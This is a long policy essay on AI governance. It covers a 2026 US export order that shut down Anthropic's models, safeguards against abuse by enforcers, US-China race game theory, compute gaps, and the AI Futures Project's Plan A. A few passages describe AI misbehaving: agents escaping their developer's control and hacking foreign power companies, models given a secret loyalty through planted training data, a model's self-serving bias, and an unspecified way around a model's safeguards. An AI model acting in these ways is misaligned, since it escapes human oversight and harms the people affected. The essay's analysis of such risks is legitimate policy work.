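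In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, which shows how an enforcer can use its power even without a law on AI. The main facts are well documented. Anthropic announced the order on 12 June, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter containing the order four days later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered questions about the order in Congress.

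The letter formally required only a licence before any foreign national could use the models. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical result as a global kill switch. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic switched the models off within hours.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without public consultation. Officials had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

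Legal experts disagree about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority plausible, but calls the letter "standardless". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or weights. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

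The two sides also disagreed about the danger. By Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the evidence showed only minor flaws and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new model. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right, because the letter gave no details of the threat.

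The June order could look like political retaliation. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. None of this proves that officials wanted revenge. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is consistent with a more general worry about hacking.

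### What the order shows about executive power

The Commerce Department had the powers to see, forbid and permit all at once. Kessler testified that other agencies did not review the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but the centre that does this is also part of the Commerce Department.

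A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler in mid-July. But the department had lifted the restrictions on 30 June after negotiating with Anthropic, so neither a court nor Congress settled the dispute. A government can benefit from a legally doubtful order if the company needs its product back before a judge can rule.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like a company whose main product the government could turn off. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government concerns. Some of this may well improve safety. But a president could use the same pressure to demand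 a model that helped with propaganda, or to make a company drop its ban on domestic surveillance.

The threat also affects companies that never receive a letter. In a June executive order, the president asked developers to share frontier models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". With that threat behind it, the voluntary programme is closer to a licensing system, but one whose criteria Congress never set.

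The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as shipments with serial numbers. The June order took effect quickly because customers could reach Fable only through a service that Anthropic controlled. Closed models therefore give a government a chokepoint that widely copied open-weight models don't.

However, the order did very little to slow AI development. It didn't prohibit further training, and it widened the gap between insiders and everyone else. The episode is better evidence that a president can control access to AI than that a president can slow its development.

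Critics with different politics wanted Congress to act. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the shortage of public facts troubling for the rule of law and asked for a legal framework. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. Written rules would protect companies from the government, even if Kessler was right when he told the committee that more regulation would not necessarily mean more national security.

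### Limiting the enforcer

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, giving powers an expiry date and requiring transparency. Courts could also review decisions. The June order offers a way to compare these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it could have changed in June | How a government might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority | A second body would have had to confirm the order within days | Appoint loyal people to both bodies |
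| Sunset clause | The order would have lapsed after, say, 14 days unless someone renewed it | Renew it routinely |
| Judicial review | A judge would have heard evidence about the flaw in the first week | Claim secrecy, or press the company to settle |
| Published decisions | Congress and rivals could have asked why the order covered only Anthropic | Make informal requests instead of issuing orders |

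Splitting authority helps only if the voting rule is right. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 10% chance of supporting an abusive ban and a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous model.

| Who can stop a model | Chance that an abusive ban succeeds | Chance that a dangerous model gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One body, acting alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three bodies | 27% | 0.8% |
| Two of three bodies | 2.8% | 10% |
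| All three bodies together | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree reduces both kinds of mistake compared with relying on one. The numbers are invented, and real bodies are never fully independent. If one president appointed all three, they might make the same mistakes, and the advantage would mostly disappear. Congress, the courts and the states could each choose members instead.

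Voting also takes time, so in an emergency one official could have the power to stop a model for a few days. The order would then lapse unless two of the three bodies extended it. This would let the official respond quickly to a real danger, but not keep the model stopped long enough to extract major concessions from the company.

How well a sunset clause limits power depends on who can renew it. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, largely because renewal needs only the president's signature. An enforcer's powers should therefore expire unless a legislature votes to keep them. The legislature should be able to renew inspections separately from bans, because if every power expired on the same day, nobody would be watching for a dangerous training run prepared for the day after.

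Judicial review would work better with a special procedure for secret evidence. A judge could hear from government and company experts in a closed session, with help from a technical adviser who worked for neither. The court would need to decide within days, because a company can lose most of its customers during an ordinary lawsuit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was a step in this direction, because it provided for a quick hearing for developers and then access to a court.

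The easiest safeguard is for the government to publish its decisions. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness. Officials could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. They should also have to publish informal requests, such as those made by phone, because otherwise they could use them to avoid the rule.

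These safeguards are much harder to create between countries. An international court can't send police into a nuclear-armed state, and a great power may ignore its decision. Countries could still publish inspection reports, set an expiry date for the whole agreement, and bar the inspecting body from owning a large data centre.

### Deterrence without a central enforcer

Another approach is to have no central enforcer. As Carlsmith explains, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hoped in 2025 that countries would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. If one country seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, a rival might hack the project or attack its data centre. Countries would know this, so they might not start such a project.

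Carlsmith finds this dangerously unstable, partly because it stops working if a country learns to defend its projects. But it grows out of existing rivalries and needs no treaty or world government. Countries also would never have to agree on what is allowed, as they would under a treaty backed by force, such as the AI Futures Project's plan to let countries destroy computing power if their agreement fails.

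Deterrence would still concentrate power inside each country. Spy agencies would detect violations and armed forces would punish them, usually in secret and under the direct command of a head of government. These institutions are among the hardest for courts and legislators to supervise. There would also be no institution with the authority to approve safe projects. A company with a harmless medical model would have no way to prove to a foreign military that it wasn't building a weapon, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

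Sabotage is also a poor defence against a domestic coup. A foreign government has a strong reason to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy, but much less reason to stop the rival's president from using existing AI against voters at home. It might even prefer the rival to become a weak dictatorship rather than remain a strong democracy.

Some restraints may need hardly any enforcement. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they examine a nuclear reactor, so countries should begin with rules that benefit each of them whatever the others do. One such rule is that a human must authorize any use of lethal force, since no army wants its own machines to start a war by accident. This rule wouldn't slow AI development, but it would help preserve soldiers' ability to refuse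 orders. A head of state planning a coup would be the person most likely to break it, so legislators and courts would still need to enforce it at home.

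## The risk of handing the lead to less accountable actors

A slowdown binds only the developers who obey it. If voters, courts and journalists can restrain those developers but not the ones who carry on, the lead passes to developers whom these checks can't reach, and the slowdown weakens the protection it was supposed to provide. This argument fails if everyone obeys, if the developers who carry on are as accountable as those who slow down, or if the slowdown ends before the others catch up.

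An American law could slow American companies while China did nothing similar, and an international agreement could give authoritarian governments time or technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, thinks people debating AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

### A test of accountability

People tend to call their own side accountable, so "accountable" needs a definition that outsiders can check. The table applies five such tests to three kinds of developer.

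| Test | American AI company | Chinese AI company | Secret military programme in a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can voters remove whoever is in charge? | They can remove the government that regulates it | No | They can remove the government, if they learn what it did |
| Can a court stop it? | Yes | Yes, unless the Communist Party objects | Rarely, because judges defer to claims of secrecy |
| Can journalists investigate it? | Yes | As far as the censors allow | Mostly through leaks |
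| Can outsiders audit its AI? | Usually only with its permission | Anyone can test the models it publishes | Only people with security clearance |
| Can its staff object? | They can resign, speak out or join a rival | They can resign, but public criticism is risky | They may go to prison for speaking out |

The July letter on pacing, signed by AI company employees, shows that American staff can object. Chinese companies are easier to audit than one might expect, because many publish their models' weights. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could examine the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking its developer for access. But published weights don't reveal who is using a company's unreleased models, or for what.

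China's AI industry is also less concentrated than America's. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. Competition among the Chinese companies limits what any one executive can do, but it doesn't restrain the Communist Party, which governs them all.

Rival companies in one country answer to the same courts and voters, so it matters less if the lead passes between them. They can still differ in how they handle audits and internal dissent, and in how much power their investors have. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so investors can't easily overrule him. Amodei argues that a careful company has more influence on its competitors when it leads, partly because they copy whatever attracts talented staff. He may be right, but any leader could use the same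 argument to avoid slowing down. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

Secret programmes can fail most of the tests even in a democracy. In 1943, a Senate committee under Harry Truman asked about a huge government construction project, which was part of the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of War asked Truman to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was for only when he became president in 1945. A slowdown that exempted the American military could therefore hand the lead to a less accountable developer within the United States.

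An agreement that covers only computing power might also hand the lead to less accountable actors. Carlsmith worries that countries would keep looking for better training methods in secret because they would expect one another to do the same. Some of this research could then move from companies, which publish a little of it, to state laboratories that publish nothing.

### A race between two countries

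When a rival might keep racing, whether a country should slow down depends on what it fears most. In Carlsmith's earlier example, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

To compare the options, suppose a world led by your own country is worth 1 to you, a world in which neither side dominates is worth 0.75, a world led by the rival is worth 0.5, and extinction is worth 0. These values are only illustrative. Assume also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

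| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 90% × 0.75 = 0.675 | 40% × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 50% × 1 = 0.5 | average of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing if the rival rushes (0.35 against 0.2) and by slowing if the rival slows (0.675 against 0.5). If the rival sees its own choices the same way, this is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by rushing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer a mutual slowdown to a race.

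In a stag hunt with these numbers, a country does better to slow if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a country that treats its rival's defection as certain will rush and give the rival a reason to do the same.

The case for slowing could be even stronger. Suppose both countries build superintelligence when they race, and humanity survives only if both succeed in controlling it. If their chances of success are independent, the chance of survival falls to 20% (50% × 40%), and rushing against a rushing rival is worth only 0.15. You would then do better by slowing even if the rival kept rushing.

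### When the main fear is the rival's rule

The conclusion changes if rule by the rival seems much worse. The next table keeps Carlsmith's extinction risks and still sets the value of the shared world halfway between the values of the two countries' victories.

| Value of the rival's rule | Both slow | You rush alone | Both rush | You slow alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Stag hunt |
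| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −1 (much worse than extinction) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.4 | You prefer a race to a mutual slowdown |

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of the rival's rule falls below about 0.11. A mutual slowdown is still better for both countries than a race, but each needs inspections and penalties to stop the other from cheating. Below −0.8, a country wouldn't want a mutual slowdown even if it were sure the rival would comply.

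Few people would consider life under a foreign dictatorship as bad as the death of everyone, and dictatorships have usually ended, although AI might make one permanent. But the leaders who decide whether to rush AI development may disagree with the people they govern. A head of government who expected to lose power, or his life, if a rival won might consider that almost as bad as everyone dying, and leaders who answer to nobody are the freest to act on such fears.

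A leader might also rush because he doesn't believe in the danger. With the rival's rule at 0.5, a leader who thought the extinction risk from rushing was below about a third would rush even if the rival slowed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect time to be on their side. He thinks they could change their minds after more incidents, or once they realize they aren't on course to catch up.

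The terms of the slowdown also matter. If the rival's rule is worth 0, a country should still slow down as long as it has at least a 56% chance of leading if the world survives. Anyone who wants to spread power therefore faces a conflict, because letting the followers catch up makes the slowdown harder to accept for a leader that fears its rivals.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has a large advantage in chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside.

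The Horinger site had an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together, these provide about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

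Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, because China spreads its chips over many data centres. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a gap of about fivefold rather than fourteenfold.

Chinese developers also rent cloud capacity outside China. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), this capacity equals about 1 million H100s this year, 12 times the size of Horinger, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

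Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were also smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 H100s, nearly enough for another Horinger.

China's position might soon get worse. Parekh describes how the US government and American AI companies moved in November to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

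### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models is harder to measure. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers couldn't easily train for those. Its figure is probably the better guide, although CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result.

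The gap also depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. It scored 32% on difficult hacking problems, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on translating software between programming languages, compared with 78%.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones and found an average gap of only four months since January 2026.

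Some recent measures suggest an even closer race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model. It also reports that DeepSeek came second on a cybersecurity test.

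The cybersecurity result is surprising because the earlier Kimi K3 did badly in a British and American study in July. It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The tests and companies differ, so the gap in hacking ability may not have closed in three months.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the new restrictions could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

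These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can use. The American lead could be larger if unreleased models are included, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### How long the United States could slow alone

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggling, spying and copying.

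This division allows a simple estimate of how long China would take to catch up. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *s* the speed of American progress after the slowdown as a fraction of its present speed, and *h* the homegrown share of Chinese progress. If the rest of Chinese progress slows along with American progress, China's speed falls to *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*, and China catches up after *L* / (*h*(1 − *s*)) months. The table assumes a lead of eight months.

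| American slowdown | Chinese progress is all homegrown | Half of it depends on American progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 32 months | 64 months |

With a four-month lead, all these times would halve. The right-hand column is also too optimistic at first, because a follower can copy what the leader has already done. If the United States stopped today, Chinese developers would still have eight months of American progress to learn from.

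The United States could therefore pause alone for perhaps four to eight months, or run at half speed for eight to 16 months, before China caught up. Running at half speed would nearly cover the 18-month wait in the draft SAFE AI Act, but only if the lead is close to eight months, and a full pause would be too short even then.

If China's best model became as capable as the best American one, China would still not immediately match American power, because with about a fifth as many chips it could run far fewer copies of the model. But better algorithms could let Chinese developers keep improving their models without more chips.

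A legislature could make the slowdown depend on how far behind China is, for instance by lifting the limits if independent tests show a gap of less than three months. It would have to choose the tests in advance, because companies that wanted to go faster would have good reason to publicize the smallest estimate. In April, DeepSeek's own figures would have triggered such a rule, while CAISI's were far from the threshold.

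### Whether slowing American companies slows China

Kokotajlo thinks slowing American AI development would be the most effective way to slow China's. Chinese developers can see from public information which approaches work for American companies, and they train models on American models' outputs, a form of distillation. They also learn from leaked secrets, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American labs.

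He estimates that his rule limiting research to 20% of each company's compute would slow American progress by 25–50%, and expects China to catch up only a little as a result. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called this an idea off the top of his head that he hadn't worked through in detail.

The argument gives a stronger reason to think that China wouldn't pull far ahead. Suppose the United States had an eight-month lead and paused for 18 months. China could catch up in the first eight months by copying. If half its progress normally depended on American ideas, it would then continue at half speed and end the pause about five months ahead, compared with ten months if all its progress were homegrown.

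Nobody knows what the homegrown share is. It could be large, because the dozens of capable companies Gul describes can also learn from one another. A Chinese company that has mostly followed others might also become more inventive once it had nobody to follow.

The United States could also slow China by making copying harder. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and American companies could act against it. If half of Chinese progress came from the United States and Americans cut off all of that half, the United States could go at half speed without the gap closing. A complete cut-off is unlikely, but a partial one would still lengthen the time available.

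### Export controls

US export controls limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies can sell to China. They are meant to slow Chinese AI development without slowing American developers. They could also let the United States slow down for longer. If the controls widened the US lead from six months to nine, American developers could work at half speed for 18 months instead of 12 before China caught up, assuming China's progress didn't depend on theirs at all.

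Huawei can't easily replace the missing chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

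Relaxing the controls could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

One argument against the export controls is that they have gaps. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that Dutch and Japanese firms could still service the chipmaking machines they had already sold to China. News of the restrictions on memory also came out six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile memory.

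The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which Rhodium Group describes as a downside that US policy had already accepted. This could seriously hurt a slowdown, because if China's industry needed no foreign machines, other countries would lose one of their few ways to enforce a limit. Building such an industry will probably take years, since Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

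Kokotajlo objects that smuggling makes an agreement harder to reach. To prove that it was complying with a slowdown, the Chinese government would have to show where its chips were, and it might not know where the smuggled ones had gone. American officials would probably suspect a secret project. He wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Amodei wants it to keep them while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

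Properly enforced controls seem worth having for a country that plans to slow down alone. Controlling the rented chips is most urgent, because they provide far more computing power than Horinger does and their owners can cut off access without seizing anything. But the Commerce Department used the same body of law against Anthropic in June, so Congress should give the department more power over chips only with the limits that the June order lacked.

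### The US–China incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have started to prepare for AI accidents. In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. Amodei praised those steps in November.

A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents escaped their developer's control and broke into Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. In a quick call, American officials could explain what had happened and help both sides shut the agents down.

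Direct communication between governments would do much less to support a slowdown. In the stag hunt, each country wants the other to slow down, whether or not it plans to do so itself, so a government that secretly intended to rush would also promise restraint. Only inspections could show whether it was keeping that promise. Either side can also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

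The hotline connects two executive branches, so legislators and the public may never learn what officials say on it. Congress could require officials to send a committee a summary of every reported incident within a few days. Legislators could then use the information without slowing the call.

### When the leader stops being accountable

People who oppose slowing down often compare America and China as they are today, and America does better on most of the tests above. But the reason for a slowdown is that very fast progress could make those tests mean little.

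An American company could then fail the tests while still subject to American law. Staff could still resign in protest, but that would matter less if AI did their work. A court could still order the company to stop, but the judge might depend on the company's models to understand the case. Voters could still change the government, but the new one might need the company as much as the old one did.

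The government could become less accountable too. Carlsmith describes Amodei's 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. Carlsmith is particularly worried about using such military dominance to enforce restraint, even if a democracy does it. Whoever commanded those forces would have little to fear from other countries and possibly little from opponents at home.

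Even a perfectly accountable American government would answer only to Americans. Indians and Nigerians can't vote in American elections, and foreigners abroad have few rights in American courts. They can bargain with Washington partly because other powers exist, so a close race between two countries may be safer for them than a decisive American victory.

A Chinese lead would still be dangerous, since the Chinese government already fails most of the tests and could use the same technology to remove remaining internal dissent. But keeping the lead protects people only if whoever holds it stays under control. Kokotajlo suggests giving the US government clear authority to stop an intelligence explosion, while having the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions. Congress could set up that oversight whether or not China slowed down, and doing so would reduce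 the US lead only slightly.

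## Plan A: a proposed US–China slowdown designed to spread power

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI without creating a new monopoly is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the US and China could agree on a slowdown called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments doing something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Even if governments tried it, he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still considers it the least bad plan he knows of.

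The story mixes advice with forecasts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as its writers expect they would. The assumption about America is generous for a plan meant to spread power, because the plan has to restrain an ambitious president, among others.

### The four principles

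1. Buy time: countries ban intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving at something like its historical pace.
2. Make research transparent: developers publish how they train their models, including the activity logs of their training data centres.
3. Let others catch up: several companies in several countries reach the frontier.
4. Keep progress reversible: if the deal fails, countries destroy the data centres they built under it.

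Kokotajlo expects slower progress and open research to spread AI with almost no other measures. During an intelligence explosion, a company six months behind the leader could fall too far behind to catch up, but at an ordinary pace it can read about the leader's methods and close the gap. However, chips would accumulate during the slowdown, and this overhang could make a new race faster than the one the deal stopped. Destroying the new data centres would remove most of the overhang.

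| Period in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | AI improves under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches the best human experts, and countries stop there while AI systems work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments hand some of their powers to AI systems, which then start to build superintelligence |

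Alexander argues against taking much longer because arms control agreements tend to collapse, a secret project would have more time to succeed, and cheaper chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. But Kokotajlo would prolong the second halt if nobody had solved alignment.

Plan A is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the economy eventually doubles about once a year, enough to grow 16-fold during a four-year presidential term. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo expects people to find this period "bewildering and scary" because they would still think at their usual speed. Even if everything went to plan, legislatures and courts would face faster change than any in history.

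### Checking what the other side is doing

Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and follow new ones from the factory to registered data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and Kokotajlo puts the share in large data centres at 99%. Sites that train models would publish their logs, while those that serve customers would keep people's conversations out of public view.

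Governments could start without new technology by sending people to touch the chips and confirm from their temperature that they are switched off. But switching off the chips would also stop companies from using them to serve customers. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits beforehand that let existing data centres run models but not train large new ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he estimated that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A crash programme to get the whole system working might take six to 18 months.

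Chips that inspectors missed could still supply a secret project. Plan A considers a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. Alexander reports its calculation that a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Home computers are less of a worry because the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and even that run used specialized AI chips.

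Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a small secret project to reach superintelligence within two years should be even more afraid of today's race, because the big companies have far more chips and could presumably get there within months. This is a good argument for some kind of slowdown, but it doesn't make the secret project harmless. Plan A would publish many of the methods that such a project needs. To counter this, it would let the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead.

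The authors disagreed about whether the public needed to see the logs. Some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo doesn't trust auditors that much, because companies or governments could corrupt them and developers could disguise dangerous work as harmless safety research. If everyone can see the logs, rival companies have the skill and the motive to point out violations. He would still be very happy with independent auditors if full publication proved politically impossible.

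Public logs would help checks on power more than private audits would. Few judges or legislators could understand the logs themselves, but they could hear from experts who disagreed with one another, and they wouldn't need an agency's permission to see the logs.

### National regulators and tradable permits

Plan A has no global regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, sees what other governments allow, and objects if something looks dangerous. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets a model pick up new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators fear it would make pre-release safety tests useless. The US president and Xi Jinping argue, and Xi agrees to ban the technique if the US does too.

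Countries also cap the number of chips and robots, partly to stop one economy from outgrowing the others. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, so the US gains a ninefold advantage after ten years.

Companies buy and trade permits under these caps, and the revenue pays for a citizens' dividend. In the story, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. If the cap quadruples each year, 60 million of that year's permits are new. Selling them would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. Alexander reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices.

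Kokotajlo thinks the dividend would spread financial power, and it would as long as the government keeps paying it. But people who live on a dividend can't strike, and a state funded by AI, like an oil state, would have little need for their work. The promise of a dividend can also be fragile. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A legislature adopting Plan A should at least ensure that no single official can reduce the dividend.

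### Could someone still stage a coup?

Publishing training methods makes it harder to build an AI system with a secret loyalty. In a mild example Kokotajlo gives, researchers found that Claude was more likely to recommend a job at Anthropic than the same job at OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone intended this. Under Plan A, outsiders could study how Anthropic had trained the model. They could do the same if they suspected a president had ordered AI systems to obey him in a constitutional crisis.

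The transparency has a gap, though. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors acknowledged that most training data would sit in a private database that only AI systems could fully examine. Someone could plant data there to make an AI secretly loyal to them, and people would have to rely on AI auditors to find it. Using auditors from several rival companies and countries would help, since a plotter would have to corrupt all of them.

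Transparency about training also reveals little about how people use a finished model. A president could ask an honest, well-documented model for help with weapons or political strategy, and the public wouldn't see the conversation. Kokotajlo admits that transparency alone wouldn't stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He also wants honest AI advisers for voters and limits on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. The authors propose a heavy tax on AI persuasion, but they dislike the idea.

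The story also includes reliable lie detectors, which voters use to test politicians' promises. Powerful people could instead use them to find and dismiss potential whistleblowers. Kokotajlo thinks a ban might be worse, because a secret military project could build the only ones. He prefers many independent suppliers. His preference seems right if lie detectors will be built anyway, but voters would also need a way to make politicians take the test.

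By 2040 in the story, preventing coups depends on AI itself. Governments still make everyday policy, but AI systems control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help anyone seize power. If the systems really have good values, this could be a stronger check than reluctant soldiers ever were. Choosing those values would be an extremely important political decision, and a mistake would be almost impossible to correct because the people who noticed it would no longer command the weapons.

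### Would companies dominate instead?

Plan A does better against corporate dominance. Companies couldn't use an intelligence explosion to turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, and competitors could copy their methods. Because many similar models would be available, a company that tried to influence elections through its model would risk losing customers.

But if everyone knows the same methods, the company with the most chips has the biggest remaining advantage, and it can also afford the most permits. Plan A predicts that AI companies will gain the most from the new economy. Like other permit schemes, Plan A would need a limit on how many permits each company can hold.

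Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, argues that companies forced to publish their discoveries would have less reason to make them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this an advantage, because nobody can uninvent a dangerous algorithm. Slower invention does suit a slowdown. The publication requirement might also discourage start-ups with a good idea but few chips, so they would need to gain more from other companies' published methods than they lose by sharing their own.

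### Joint domination by the US and China

The plan offers the least protection against an alliance between the two governments that run it. In one of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 war games, the US president became a dictator and made a deal with Xi to divide the world. Europe and many Americans tried to stop them, with little success. About ten of the games began with the assumption that the two countries wanted a Plan A-style deal, and these had better outcomes on average. That is mildly encouraging, but a few role-playing exercises can't show how real leaders would behave.

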